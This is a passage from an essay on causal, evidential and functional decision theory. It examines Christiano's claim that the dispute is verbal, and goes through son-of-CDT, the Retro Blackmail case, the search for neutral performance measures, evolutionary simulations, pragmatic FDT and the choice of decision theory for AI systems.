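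He does allow for one disagreement about facts. A traveller who seems to be at the cash machine might exist only in the driver's imagination as he guesses what she would do. If she cares about the real traveller either way, she is in much the same position as the agent who might be the predictor's simulation. Deciding to pay gains the real traveller at least $999,000 if she is imaginary and costs $1,000 if she is real, so even under CDT she should pay if she thinks there is more than a one in a thousand chance that she is imaginary. Two people could therefore disagree about paying because they disagree about whether a traveller the driver imagines could wonder where she is.

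For everyday life, Christiano suggests a rule of thumb of considering both the direct consequences of a decision and the consequences of other people having believed that you would make it. For example, someone tempted to reveal a secret because it would do some good should also consider that nobody would have told her the secret if they had known she reveals secrets. He says the rule looks silly at first, but working through the details brought him closer to it than he expected. He guesses that decision theory accounts for about a third of the variation in what to do in such cases, and that much of this third comes from complicated analysis rather than the core philosophical issues.

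In Newcomb's problem, the rule gives the same figures as FDT. Taking both boxes gains $1,000 directly but loses an average of $980,000 because the predictor is likely to have expected it, so one-boxing is better by $979,000. The rule doesn't obviously help the twins, though, because neither twin's choice has to depend on a belief about the other, and so there may be no such belief whose consequences they could count.

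### The earlier comment

Christiano had been harder on CDT in the *Why one-box?* comment about playing a prisoner's dilemma against a mirror. (Robert Unwin, who replied to the comment, identifies it as Christiano's.) Christiano argues there that the burden of proof is on CDT, because he knows of no serious argument for it and can explain away the intuition behind it. He adds that CDT may have met this burden without his knowing.

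He also gives two arguments for the other side. First, he argues that a sophisticated form of EDT, which he identifies with UDT, performs well in every case he and others have considered. A theory of which acts are good should lead to good outcomes, so he counts this as strong evidence, though not as proof. Second, he argues that an agent should choose between outcomes she thinks possible. If a predictor never errs, nobody takes both boxes and finds the million, yet a causal theorist includes that outcome in her calculation.

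This second argument has a technical problem, which Unwin points out. Written out, EDT's conditional probability is:

> P(outcome | act) = P(outcome and act) / P(act)

An agent who knows that she follows EDT, and knows what it requires, gives the act it rules out a probability of zero. EDT's formula then divides by zero, so she can't calculate how good that act would have been. The argument also supports only half of UDT. If it is a fault to consider outcomes that contradict what one knows, an updateless agent has that fault too. In the Bomb case, she gives great weight to worlds in which the Left box is empty, though she can see a bomb in it.

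Christiano also asks why causal connections should get special treatment. Unwin's account of CDT's history suggests that they matter because they still hold when people act on them. For example, people with white teeth get less lung cancer, because smoking stains teeth, but whitening everyone's teeth would break that correlation and wouldn't prevent any cancer. This reason doesn't clearly favour two-boxing, though. If the predictor stays 99% accurate however people come to their choices, the link between one-boxing and a full box also holds when people act on it.

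Christiano's two statements are compatible, because most of the comment is about causal and evidential reasoning, while the only dispute he calls semantic in the interview is the one about updating. However, he sounds less confident in the interview that CDT lacks serious support. He also treats good outcomes in the comment as evidence about which acts are good, whereas in the interview he allows that a causal theorist could agree about which agents do well and still call other acts "right".

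### The argument in steps

Christiano doesn't set out his argument formally, but it goes roughly like this:

1. A causal theorist who could choose what kind of agent to be, or to build, should choose one that doesn't always take the act that is right under CDT.
2. So causal and updateless theorists agree about which kind of agent is best.
3. They also agree about the facts of each case.
4. If they agree about all this, then they differ only over how to use words like "right" and which questions interest them, and not over anything true or false.
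5. An agent still has to reason in some way and think of her choice in some way, and this has consequences.
6. So the question worth asking is how to reason.

The third premise is mostly safe, apart from Christiano's own exception about being inside someone's head. The others need more care.

### How much causal theorists concede

There is good support for the first premise. *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, a post that argues for one-boxing, reports that even causal theorists think someone who can precommit to taking one box should do so. Schwarz, who defends CDT, calls this uncontroversial if the predictor has not yet made the prediction. Garfinkel, who is sympathetic to CDT, says that neither he nor the few other sympathisers he knows would build systems that always follow CDT, though he notes that this is a small sample.

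But the concession may not be about reasoning. Schwarz uses "committing" to mean turning one's future self into an automaton that is sure to take one box. The automaton only carries out the plan and no longer decides anything on the basis of its information and goals. A causal theorist would equally recommend a pill, a contract or a new way of thinking, provided it worked. Recommending the pill doesn't make taking it a better way to reason, just as the father in Parfit's example didn't reason better by taking a drug to defeat the robber.

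The concession also covers only commitments that someone actually makes. Christiano says the traveller *would have* committed to paying. If she did commit herself in the desert, a causal theorist can explain why that was sensible. If she didn't consider the question until she reached the cash machine, the causal theorist will tell her to keep the money, while Christiano's rule of thumb implies that she should pay, so they disagree about what she should do and not just about how to describe it.

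Bensinger thinks this gap makes the second premise much weaker. A causal agent who could rewrite herself would adopt a rule that supporters of FDT call "son of CDT". Under this rule, she would take other people's predictions of her into account only if they were made after the rewrite. Bensinger gives the example of a group of voters who do better if they coordinate. He says someone who adopted the rule at 20 would coordinate with friends because they came to think alike during a summer together after her twentieth birthday, but not because they grew up together and had the same teachers. Garfinkel doubts that she would coordinate even in the first case. Changing only herself wouldn't cause her friends to vote differently, so he thinks she would ignore such correlations altogether. On his reading, the rule is less peculiar but further from FDT. He also became less sure during the discussion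 that the different criteria recommend building the same agents.

Bensinger's strongest example is still the copying of human minds, which would make the two theories' advice differ in practice. The example is consistent with what Christiano said, because he called only the dispute about updating semantic, and updating plays no part in the twins' dilemma. But it does mean that his diagnosis can't be extended to the whole dispute between CDT and LDT. Christiano's table puts Yudkowsky in the same row as CDT, as if the two differed only over updating. They also differ over whether dependence has to be physical, as MacDermott and colleagues showed in their comparison of the theories, and the table omits that difference.

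### Whether anything true or false is left

The fourth premise assumes that people who agree about the facts and about the best kind of agent have no truth about rationality left to disagree about. A causal theorist who believes in a correct criterion will reject this, and so will some of her opponents. Bensinger says that if "CDT is the most rational decision theory" is true in some substantive sense, people should admit it even if that makes it harder for them to take one box. But he doesn't think anyone has given a good argument for it, because the arguments he has seen are either circular or rest only on a feeling that CDT is right.

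Bensinger also thinks that each side suspects the other of a mistake in reasoning. Causal theorists suspect functional theorists of magical thinking, since trying to influence a sealed box by choosing well looks like superstition. He answers that magical thinking should cause practical losses somewhere, and that the charge becomes less convincing the more often FDT does better. Functional theorists suspect causal theorists of imagining themselves as free agents who act on the world from outside. Suppose a predictor rewards people who would take one box whatever they see, but errs 1% of the time, and an agent finds the second box empty. Taking the visible $1,000 can feel like getting away with something. Bensinger compares her to a factory robot whose designer accepts a few failures in return for good results the rest of the time. If her choice is only the output of a rule, he sees nothing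 strange in her following it even when the box is empty.

Neither accusation is about the meaning of "right". However, each theorist can deny the mistake that the other suspects. A causal theorist can accept that her choices have causes, and a functional theorist doesn't think that her choice sends a signal to the box. They will still disagree about whether to take the visible $1,000.

In another reply, which grants Christiano more, Bensinger says that even if there is no objective answer to whether we should judge decision theories by their success, showing that an argument is merely verbal is a typical job for analytic philosophers. Chalmers also values this work, because he thinks diagnosing a verbal dispute either dissolves it or reduces it to the more basic disagreement behind it, and he counts both as progress. This gives philosophers a good reason not to leave the two communities to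 their separate vocabularies, but no reason to think that the dispute is more than verbal.

Bensinger also rejects the idea that people who design machines and people who advise humans are asking different questions. He thinks good decisions, like arithmetic, follow the same rules for people and machines. Garfinkel accepts this. His distinction between a criterion and a procedure applies to both brains and machines, so one community's interest in machines doesn't explain the disagreement by itself.

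### Choosing how to think

The fifth premise is that an agent's way of reasoning has consequences. Nobody denies this, but it is less clear how much choice she has about how she reasons. One participant in *Why one-box?* doubts that people can always act consistently over time, and asks whether someone who could see the lives of close friends in both boxes of the transparent version would leave one box behind, even if she had earlier wished to be a person who would. Another replied that she probably wouldn't, and so would probably never see the second box full. Unwin thinks that following an argument for one-boxing doesn't change a human being the way editing changes a program. Someone brought up on such arguments might still grab the money when she sees it.

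If so, the question of how to reason is partly about training and habit. That fits Christiano's advice for everyday life, which is a rule of thumb about being trustworthy. It also gives people a reason to care how they describe their choices. Bensinger points out that someone who keeps praising two-boxing as the rational choice will probably find it harder to become a one-boxer, even when she ought to become one by CDT's own standard.

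A causal theorist can accept all of this and still reject the conclusion that only the useful question is worth asking. Pascal argued that believing in God is in our interest, but someone convinced by his argument still doesn't know whether God exists. Likewise, if the correct criterion of rationality is self-effacing, we can't learn which acts are rational by finding the most useful way to reason.

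The causal theorist can also reject the view, from Christiano's earlier comment, that success is evidence of rationality. Schwarz compares the usual argument for one-boxing to the argument that you should fly first class because everyone there is rich, most people in economy are comparatively poor, and you can choose where to sit. No decision theorist would accept that argument, since buying a first-class ticket doesn't make you rich. The comparison works against anyone who argues only from the wealth of one-boxers, but it works less well against FDT. A passenger's bank balance doesn't depend on what her decision function returns when she buys a ticket, so a functional theorist would also tell her to sit in economy.

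### Fruitfulness as a reason

Unwin makes a related argument about usefulness in *Why one-box?*. He argues that thinking about agents as programs has been so fruitful for research that people should pursue it, even if nobody can show that judging single decisions is incoherent. He compares this with Bayesian probability, which treats probabilities as degrees of belief that people revise in response to evidence. He thinks no foundational argument for the Bayesian view is overwhelming, but that philosophers should study it because it has clarified scientific reasoning and statistics and has worked well in machine learning.

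Unwin's examples of success include Newcomb's problem, the prisoner's dilemma against a copy and the stag hunt. In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, but each can catch a hare alone. Suppose half a stag is worth 4 to each hunter and a hare is worth 3. A causal agent should go after the stag only if she is more than 75% confident that the other hunter will, even if the other hunter is her exact copy. If she treats both of them as running one program, she only has to compare 4 with 3. Unwin also credits the approach with showing how decision-making is connected to logic and computability, which he thinks philosophers had barely discussed.

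He then argues that crediting gains to single decisions can be unhelpful. If someone plays the lottery ten times and wins on the last try, her last choice of numbers caused her to win. But if people who play as she does lose money on average, the lesson is about how she makes such choices. The person who started the discussion replies that this is why causal theorists judge decisions by their expected results. By that standard her last ticket was a bad decision too, so the example doesn't favour either approach.

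Unwin's other comparison, to inconsistent axioms, is more helpful. A one-boxer's program logically determines how much she gets, though it doesn't physically cause the box to be full. When a set of axioms is inconsistent, mathematicians may be able to identify the axiom responsible, even though it didn't cause anything. Unwin hopes theorists could similarly trace an agent's gains to particular parts of her program. He offers this only as a sketch, and it would need the account of logical dependence that FDT still lacks.

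Fruitfulness is a good reason to study something, but a causal theorist could join this research without changing her mind about what to do in front of the boxes. Christiano also has a different kind of usefulness in mind, which is making the people who use a way of thinking better off. Leading to interesting theorems doesn't guarantee that benefit and isn't necessary for it, since a rule such as "keep your promises" can make people much better off without leading to any theorems.

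### Carnap's frameworks

Rudolf Carnap held that many key disputes in philosophy are verbal, and Chalmers notes that he applied this to questions about what exists in "Empiricism, Semantics, and Ontology". In that essay, Carnap distinguishes questions asked within a linguistic framework, a set of rules for talking about some kind of thing, from questions about the framework as a whole. Within the framework of numbers, one can prove that there is a prime number greater than 100. If a philosopher asks whether numbers *really* exist, Carnap thinks the question has no true or false answer. He thinks people can only make a practical decision about whether to talk in terms of numbers, based on how simple and fruitful such talk is for their purposes.

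Christiano doesn't mention Carnap, but the comparison makes his argument more precise. Suppose CDT and UDT are two frameworks for using the word "right". It is true in CDT that taking both boxes is right, and true in UDT that taking one box is right. Asking which is *really* right would then be like asking whether numbers really exist, and the only question left would be which framework to use.

The comparison fails in one respect. Someone can use the language of numbers without giving up other ways of talking, and she can learn to describe her options in both the causal and the logical framework. But in Newcomb's problem she has to take either one box or both, so she still needs to know which framework to act on.

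Choosing a framework is itself a decision, so an agent needs some way to evaluate it. Suppose she is about to play the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of herself and is considering a framework in which cooperating is right. If she counts only what adopting it would cause, it will cost her $1,000, because her copy's choice stays the same. If she assumes that her copy will adopt whatever she adopts, it will gain her $999,000. When the traveller is still in the desert, both ways of counting favour becoming someone who pays, so Christiano's practical question has an answer that both camps can accept. In the case of the copy, the camps disagree about which framework is more useful for the same reason that they disagreed about which act is right.

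## How to tell which way of reasoning is more useful

To judge ways of reasoning by their results, we must first decide what counts as a result. When a person adopts a way of reasoning, she changes some things, and other things merely match her choice. Causal and functional theorists agree about which of these to count in some cases but not in others, and a small change to one example is enough to make them disagree.

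### The same two programs at two different times

Suppose a designer has written two programs to play Newcomb's problem for her. The first takes one box and the second takes both, and she must choose which to send. The prizes are the usual ones, and the predictor is right 99% of the time.

In one version, the predictor reads the program she sends before deciding whether to fill the opaque box, so her choice of program affects the forecast. Causal and functional designers agree that the one-boxing program is worth $990,000 and the two-boxing program $11,000.

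In the other version, the predictor examined the designer yesterday, forecast which program she would send, and filled the box or left it empty. She chooses today. With *p* as her credence that the box is full, the figures are now:

| | Value to a causal designer | Value to a functional designer |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxing program | *p* × $1,000,000 | $990,000 |
| Two-boxing program | *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000 | $11,000 |

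The programs, the prizes and the predictor's accuracy are the same as before, and both designers want only money. But the causal designer now thinks the two-boxing program is more useful by $1,000, while the functional designer still thinks the one-boxing program is more useful by $979,000.

Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, describe a similar reversal in a single agent. A CDT agent that can rewrite its own code is going to play a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. Each copy gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Events happen in this order:

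1. The agent may rewrite itself.
2. Someone copies it.
3. Each copy may rewrite itself.
4. The copies play.

At step 1, the agent should make itself a cooperator, because the copy will inherit the change and both will get 2 points instead of 1. But if it misses that chance, it should stay as it is at step 3. The copies are causally separate by then, so becoming a cooperator would lose the agent a point whatever the other copy did. The other copy reasons in the same way, so each gets 1 point. The agent wants the same thing at both steps, but it can affect less at step 3.

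FDT doesn't favour cooperative programs in every version of this case. Suppose an outside engineer can reprogram one copy after the copying without changing the other. Soares and Fallenstein agree with the causal theorist that the engineer should make that copy defect, since this won't affect what the other copy does.

### Son-of-CDT

Soares and Fallenstein describe son-of-CDT more exactly. It is the rule a CDT agent would adopt if it could rewrite itself. An agent that rewrites itself at time *t* should from then on do whatever would have been best according to causal reasoning carried out at *t*.

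Suppose an agent uses causal decision theory (CDT) at noon to choose a rule for its later decisions. At two o'clock it faces two Newcomb problems with equally accurate predictors, one of whom examined it at eleven and the other at one. It takes only one box from the one o'clock predictor, because adopting the rule helped cause that predictor to fill the box. It takes both boxes from the eleven o'clock predictor, because nothing it did at noon could affect a forecast made at eleven. CDT judges the adoption of a rule by its effects, so the agent has no reason to adopt one that gives up $1,000 when the forecast has already been made.

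Bensinger thinks nothing justifies treating the two predictors differently, and that the difference exists only because the agent began with CDT. He finds this ugly. He also objects that CDT agents must be able to rewrite themselves to do well by CDT's own standard. And an agent using son-of-CDT already leaves money behind when it faces later predictors, so it has given up the principle of never making things definitely worse, which he thinks was CDT's main attraction. He asks why it doesn't then become fully updateless.

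Garfinkel replies that he doesn't see what is ugly about the rule, and that even if it were ugly, he wouldn't think that had much to do with whether CDT is the correct criterion of rationality. The causal theorist can also explain why the agent shouldn't switch fully to FDT: the full switch would cost it $1,000 with every early predictor and wouldn't cause any gain in return. This is a good explanation if we measure usefulness causally. A functional theorist would point out that the agent will average $11,000 from early predictors, while FDT agents average $990,000.

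Asking whether each theory recommends itself doesn't settle this disagreement, because the test counts against plain CDT without favouring FDT over son-of-CDT. Yudkowsky and Soares say that FDT is, as far as they know, "reflectively stable in fair problems", which means that an FDT agent never has reason to change its decision theory. Even an FDT agent holding a blackmailer's letter wouldn't want to switch to CDT briefly in order to pay. CDT fails the test by its own standard. Son-of-CDT seems to pass, because the agent keeps judging everything, including any later rewriting, by causal reasoning as of the moment when it adopted the rule.

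### Retro Blackmail

Soares and Fallenstein designed a case called Retro Blackmail to show how son-of-CDT can lose money. It builds on a simpler case in which an AI system has grown rich by trading shares. An honest researcher, who can predict what any AI system will do by studying its code, gets hold of the system's code and writes a computer virus. If he releases the virus, he and the system will each lose at least $150 million unless the system pays him $100 million within a day. He will release it only if he is confident that the system will pay. Once the virus is out, paying is cheaper than refusing, so a CDT system pays. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus, which he would not have done if he had expected the system to refuse.

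With enough warning, a CDT system could protect itself by rewriting itself to refuse such demands before the researcher got its code. In Retro Blackmail, it doesn't have that chance. It can install a patch that would make it refuse all such demands, but only after the researcher has taken its original code and before he decides about the virus. He bases his forecast on the original code, and the forecast includes whether the system will rewrite itself.

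The system reasons causally that the researcher is studying a separate instance of its original code, and that nothing it does now will affect what that instance does. Let *q* be its credence that the researcher will release the virus. FDT instead treats the system and the instance as giving the same answer to the same question, so the expected losses are:

| | CDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|
| Install the patch, then refuse | *q* × $150 million | $0 |
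| Decline the patch, then pay | *q* × $100 million | $100 million |

The CDT system declines the patch if it thinks there is any chance of blackmail. If it is sure that the virus is coming, it would even pay $49 million to avoid the patch, since that plus the $100 million ransom is still less than the $150 million in damage. Son-of-CDT doesn't help, because the system can't adopt it early enough. The original code existed before the system made any choices, so the system would have declined the patch even on its first day.

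Choosing a policy in advance doesn't solve this problem on its own. Soares and Fallenstein say that an updateless version of CDT, which chooses a policy but uses causal counterfactuals, would refuse in the simpler case but pay in Retro Blackmail. To refuse there too, the system has to treat its own answer and the instance's answer as logically connected.

However, a causal *designer* needn't build a system with this weakness. While she is writing the original code, her choices still affect what the researcher will read, so she should write a system that refuses. The case is therefore better evidence against leaving the machine to improve its own decision theory, which is how Soares and Fallenstein use it, and doesn't show that causal designers build worse machines. They had asked why programmers should work on decision theory if an intelligent system could correct its own mistakes. A system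 that starts with CDT wouldn't correct this weakness, because it isn't a mistake by CDT's standards.

### Looking for a neutral measure

In *The lack of performance metrics for CDT versus EDT, etc.*, Caspar Oesterheld argues that there is no agreed measure of which theory does better, even in a single problem. He suspects that choosing a measure is as hard as choosing a theory, and that it is fairly easy to get from a plausible measure to a plausible theory and back.

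In Newcomb's problem, if we measure how much money each act would get the agent, given what is already in the boxes, two-boxing wins by $1,000, as CDT implies. If we compare the average takings of people who take one box and people who take two, one-boxing wins by $979,000, as EDT implies. If we measure what the agent would get if her decision function returned each answer, one-boxing wins by the same amount, as FDT implies. EDT's measure and FDT's give different results in the case of the gene for chewing gum, where people who chew have more abscesses but nobody gets an abscess because of what her decision function returns.

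Average takings may seem to be the neutral choice, since anyone can calculate them from bank statements without knowing any decision theory. But we still have to decide whose statements to include. Another case from Soares and Fallenstein, called Evidential Blackmail, illustrates this well because CDT and FDT agree about it. An AI system thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher finds out whether the scandal is real and predicts, without error, whether the system would pay $100 million on receiving a certain message. He sends the message if there is no scandal and the system would pay, or if there is a scandal and the system wouldn't pay. The message explains all this and asks for the money. Averaged over all systems of each kind, the losses are:

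> Systems that would pay: 0.996 × $100 million + 0.004 × $150 million = $100.2 million
>
> Systems that would refuse: 0.004 × $150 million = $0.6 million

Refusing looks far better. But among systems that receive the message, those that pay lose $100 million each and those that refuse lose $150 million each. An evidential theorist who counts only the systems that receive the message concludes that paying is better. Under both CDT and FDT, the system should refuse, because paying does nothing to prevent the scandal.

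Functional theorists can't simply point to the wealth of people who face a problem, either. In one online exchange, a participant imagined a predictor who never errs and lets every two-boxer play Newcomb's game, but only 0.01% of one-boxers. The one-boxers who play leave with $1,000,000 and the two-boxers with $1,000, but one-boxers as a whole, including those who never get to play, average only $100. Another participant would therefore take both boxes. A functional theorist who chooses a policy should reason the same way, which means that the measure she cares about isn't the average wealth of the players.

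A measure also has to specify which alternatives an agent really has. *Decision Theory Anti-realism* describes a "Floating Decision Theory", which advises someone who has fallen off the Empire State Building to float gently to the ground. Floating would be better than falling, but a theory deserves no credit for recommending something that nobody can do. Functional theorists can make this objection to CDT, which gives weight to the prospect of taking both boxes and finding the million. Causal theorists can make it to FDT, which requires an agent to consider that a function might return something other than what it does return. Both sides can therefore accept the principle and still disagree about which options are impossible.

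It may be more promising to look for losses that a theory's own followers can foresee. In 2021, Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer published a case in which a CDT agent willingly makes a bet that loses money on average. Suppose, for example, that a seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and a customer may buy one or neither. The seller has already put $3 in each box that she predicted the customer wouldn't buy, and her prediction is right 75% of the time. She can't have predicted that the customer would buy both, so at least one box contains $3, and the customer should think that at least one of them has a 50% chance or more of containing it. Under CDT, buying that box is worth at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50, so the customer should buy it. But there is a 75% chance that the seller predicted this and left that box empty, so the customer loses an average of $1 − 0.25 × $3 = $0.25.

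Before entering the shop, a CDT agent can work out that it will buy a box and lose 25 cents on average, so it would pay up to that amount to stay outside. Once inside, though, it never sees refusing both boxes as the best option. This is closer to neutral evidence than Newcomb's problem, because the agent loses money it already had and could have kept. A causal theorist can still say that the agent should judge each purchase by what it causes, and that its misfortune is that it couldn't stay out of the shop. The example also doesn't favour FDT over evidential decision theory, since an evidential theorist would refuse both boxes too.

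### Tournaments and evolution

Someone on LessWrong proposed settling the matter with an experiment similar to the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran in the 1980s, in which programs played repeated prisoner's dilemmas. The experiment would put followers of each decision theory in a simulated world with Newcomb predictors, drivers who might rescue hitchhikers, and police who offer prisoners deals, and compare how much money they make.

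Another participant replied that the result would depend on how often each kind of problem came up, unless one theory did at least as well in every problem and better in some. The critic who invented genetic decision theory agrees. FDT agents would do worse in a world with many cases like Procreation, in which a man's existence depends on whether his father followed the same theory, but better in a world full of bets open only to people who can be trusted to pay if they lose. An agent that could tell which kind of problem it faced could use whichever theory does best there, and this combined rule would do at least as well as any single theory. But the participant who suggested this rule thinks that an agent that knew that much in advance would have hardly any decision left to make.

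Organisers could leave out unfair problems, such as a world whose government tortures everyone who believes in FDT. A reply in *functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* claims only that FDT wins in fair problems such as Parfit's hitchhiker. But organisers would still have to decide how many hitchhiker cases to include for each Procreation case.

Tournaments also have a timing problem, because organisers normally choose the programs before the games begin, and the other players react to the programs they meet. A tournament is therefore like the version of the designer's choice in which the predictor hasn't looked yet, and causal theorists already agree that the one-boxing program is better in that version. They would expect FDT programs to do well, and could enter an FDT program themselves.

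*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (Topper, 2020) uses a simulation to test which decision theory earns the most utility. Topper thinks this is more productive than arguing about which theory makes the most metaphysical sense. The simulation starts with a large population, such as 10,000 agents, and pairs them at random for perhaps 100 rounds. It then copies 1% of the agents, with high earners more likely to be copied, and removes another 1%, with low earners more likely to be removed. It also gives 0.1% a new type at random. This repeats over many generations.

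The first game is a prisoner's dilemma with these payoffs for one player:

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 7 | 1 |
| Player defects | 10 | 4 |

A third of the agents always defect, a third always cooperate, and a third follow FDT. The defectors stand in for CDT agents, who would defect against anyone. Before playing, each agent receives a signal about its opponent's type. The signal is correct 90% of the time and gives each of the two wrong types 5% of the time. CDT agents ignore the signal, because their acts can't affect a signal that their opponent has already received. FDT agents use it to judge how likely their opponent is to be another FDT agent.

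Topper's figures are enough to work out roughly how the first generation should do. Suppose that the two signals in each game are independent, and that FDT agents cooperate only when the signal says their opponent is another FDT agent. When two of them meet, both cooperate 81% of the time, and each averages 6.70 points. The average scores are then:

| | Against a defector | Against a cooperator | Against an FDT agent | Overall |
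|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defector | 4.00 | 10.00 | 4.30 | 6.10 |
| Cooperator | 1.00 | 7.00 | 1.30 | 3.10 |
| FDT agent | 3.85 | 9.85 | 6.70 | 6.80 |

FDT agents do slightly worse than defectors against everyone except each other, but their success with each other more than makes up for it. If the cooperators died out, however, FDT agents who kept to this rule would earn more than defectors only while they made up more than about 6% of the population. Topper reports that FDT performed well against its competitors and hopes such results will help dissolve the argument about what rationality is.

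The study makes the benefits of FDT concrete, but the signals in this game depend on an agent's type, and causal theorists already accept that an agent can do better by being a different type. A CDT agent that could rewrite itself before the signals went out would become an FDT agent. The study also mostly leaves out evidential agents, because Topper regards EDT as unpopular and flawed. Someone on LessWrong complained that this left out FDT's more serious rival. EDT also recommends cooperating in games between agents that are similar enough, so it is hard to know how much of FDT's success depends on its special account of logical dependence.

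### What each theory costs to use

A theory that picks better acts could still be less useful if nobody can follow it. CDT is easier to run because, as Christiano noted, it doesn't require an agent to have a strong model of itself. The agent has to know what its acts will cause, but not which other processes will reach the same conclusions. Topper thinks FDT's biggest open problem is the lack of a method for finding such connections in raw data. EDT is sometimes even easier to run than CDT, because correlations are easier to find than causes. Topper gives the example of a vacuum-cleaning robot that knows only where each movement will take it and that sucking removes dirt. The robot can plan well without distinguishing causes from correlations.

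CDT is also harder to apply than it looks in a diagram. To intervene on an act, one must first represent it as a single variable, although it comes from many transistors or neurons. Soares and Fallenstein mention an agent that spreads itself over several machines, which makes it hard to say where the agent ends and its surroundings begin. They also mention an agent that might overheat if it thinks too hard, a danger that a diagram without the transistors might not show. FDT has the same problems, because its diagrams also have a variable for the act, so neither theory comes with complete instructions for applying it.

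FDT can save its followers the cost of making commitments. In Topper's version of Parfit's hitchhiker, the agent loses the equivalent of $1,000,000 if the driver leaves it in the desert, the fare is $1,000, and the driver judges correctly 70% of the time:

> Willing to pay: 0.7 × (−$1,000) + 0.3 × (−$1,000,000) = −$300,700
>
> Unwilling to pay: 0.7 × (−$1,000,000) + 0.3 × $0 = −$700,000

A CDT agent in the desert would pay up to $399,300 for a way to bind itself to paying the driver. An FDT agent doesn't need one, because it will pay in town anyway and the driver can often tell. This figure assumes that the driver leaves behind any agent wrongly judged unwilling to pay. The saving could justify a good deal of extra computing for an agent that often deals with people who can read its intentions, but CDT may be more useful for an agent that rarely does.

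### Pragmatic FDT

A recent proposal called pragmatic FDT tries to keep most of CDT's cheapness while getting many of the benefits of FDT. Its inventor, a decision theorist sympathetic to FDT, gives up on defining in general when two algorithms are the same. The agent looks for practical evidence that some process in the world matches its own, and uses CDT if it finds nothing helpful. The agent decides in four steps:

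1. **Baseline.** It works out which act CDT recommends and how much utility to expect from it.
2. **Search.** It looks for processes in the world that probably match its own decision process.
3. **Evaluation.** For each possible match, it finds the best rule for turning what it sees into acts, assuming that the matching process will follow the same rule. It weights the result by the probability that the match is real, and assumes that the world otherwise behaves as CDT expected.
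4. **Choice.** It adopts the rule with the highest expected utility if that beats the baseline. If no rule does, it performs the act from step 1.

Two processes match if relabelling the inputs and outputs of one turns it into the other. MacAskill's two calculators match because a rule for adding and removing minus signs converts one calculator's answers into the other's, so it doesn't matter what the sign "really" means. The match can also be partial. Two negotiators may have little in common except how they respond to a low offer, and that is enough if a low offer is all that matters.

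Programmers and scientists already have methods for gathering evidence that two processes match. The easiest cases are exact copies and the same code running on different machines. Different code can also match, as when two sorting programs always produce the same list from the same input. If the agent can't see inside a process, it can try many inputs and look for one on which the two processes give different outputs. With a Newcomb predictor, it can check the predictor's record and use randomised trials to find out whether the predictions follow people's decisions or only their genes.

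For example, suppose an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays each player $1,000,000. The agent thinks there is an 80% chance that the other player's program matches its own, and it expects the other player to defect if the programs don't match. The expected value of cooperating is 0.8 × $1,000,000 = $800,000. The agent cooperates because this is more than the baseline of $1,000, which it would get if both players followed CDT and defected. In a stag hunt where CDT already recommends hunting the stag, the agent may find that the programs match perfectly but gain nothing from the match.

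This approach also explains why the right choice in Newcomb's problem might change suddenly as the predictor becomes more sophisticated, which MacAskill considered an embarrassment for FDT. If the predictor goes only by nationality, the agent finds no useful match and takes both boxes, as it usually will with a shrewd human judge whose insight is limited. If the predictor runs a full simulation, the agent takes one box. An agent clever enough to tell whether it is inside the simulation takes one box there and both boxes outside. The inventor expects the advice to change wherever a useful match appears or disappears.

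The search can be very difficult, and an agent may miss a match that would have helped it. The inventor accepts this and its consequence, that two agents with different abilities may properly choose differently in the same situation. A program that assumed it could always find any existing match might also run into logical contradictions.

A more awkward problem is that the baseline depends on what the agent expects to do. Under CDT, two-boxing is worth *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000, where *p* is the agent's probability that the box is full. An agent that expects to find a match and take one box should set *p* at 0.99, which makes the baseline $991,000. One-boxing is worth only $990,000, so the agent would fall back on CDT and take both boxes. If it expects to take both boxes, *p* is 0.01 and the baseline is $11,000, so it would take one. The inventor evidently means the baseline to be what a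 CDT agent would actually get, since the proposal compares mutual cooperation with mutual defection. Defining it that way easily fixes the problem, but a causal theorist has no reason to accept the definition. She would also reject the evaluation step, where the agent counts the matching process's behaviour as if it depended on the agent's choice. So pragmatic FDT may be a usable rule for people who already accept this way of counting, but it can't persuade anyone else.

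### What to build into a machine

Someone building an AI system may not need a neutral measure if the rival theories recommend building the same system. Buck Shlegeris, who worked at MIRI when he discussed the question online, thought Christiano might be too charitable in assuming that they do. He wanted to know whether people who doubt updateless theories agree that nobody should build a CDT agent. He also pointed out that a CDT agent asked to choose a decision theory for an AI would choose some version of son-of-CDT, which isn't UDT. He found MacAskill's and Schwarz's criticisms of FDT unpersuasive, though he was uneasy about disagreeing with the most obvious experts.

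Garfinkel, who is sympathetic to CDT, expects the theories to agree in most cases, usually by recommending a system that takes one box. He therefore doubts that AI researchers urgently need to know which theory has the correct criterion of rationality. But he accepts that the theories might disagree where "acausal cooperation" matters, meaning cooperation between parties whose choices match even though neither affects the other.

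Suppose, for example, that two laboratories are each building a system, and that the systems will meet once in a prisoner's dilemma without being able to inspect each other. The designers have similar training and reason in similar ways. With the payoffs of 0 to 3 points from Soares and Fallenstein's example, suppose there is a 90% chance that the two designers make the same choice. A functional designer who attributes this to their shared reasoning calculates:

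> Build a cooperator: 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8
>
> Build a defector: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2

She builds a cooperator, and would whenever the chance of a match was above 75%. A causal designer can't affect what the other laboratory builds, so she builds a defector, which gets her one more point whatever the other designer does. If a single designer were building both systems, the two theories would agree. Soares and Fallenstein also suggest that an AI system could face a prisoner's dilemma with its own programmers, who understand it well enough to predict it 90% of the time.

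Bensinger thinks the strange behaviour that CDT and EDT recommend is a sign that people don't yet understand how decision-making works, and that this could matter for understanding intelligent systems in general. He says that fear of someone building CDT into a powerful machine isn't the main reason people at MIRI study decision theory. He doesn't mind if a machine comes to reason well without being explicitly programmed to, as long as it is safe and people can still see the features that make it safe. Garfinkel doubts that finding the correct criterion would help people much in understanding intelligent systems. He says that learning that hedonistic utilitarianism is true wouldn't teach us much about computer science.

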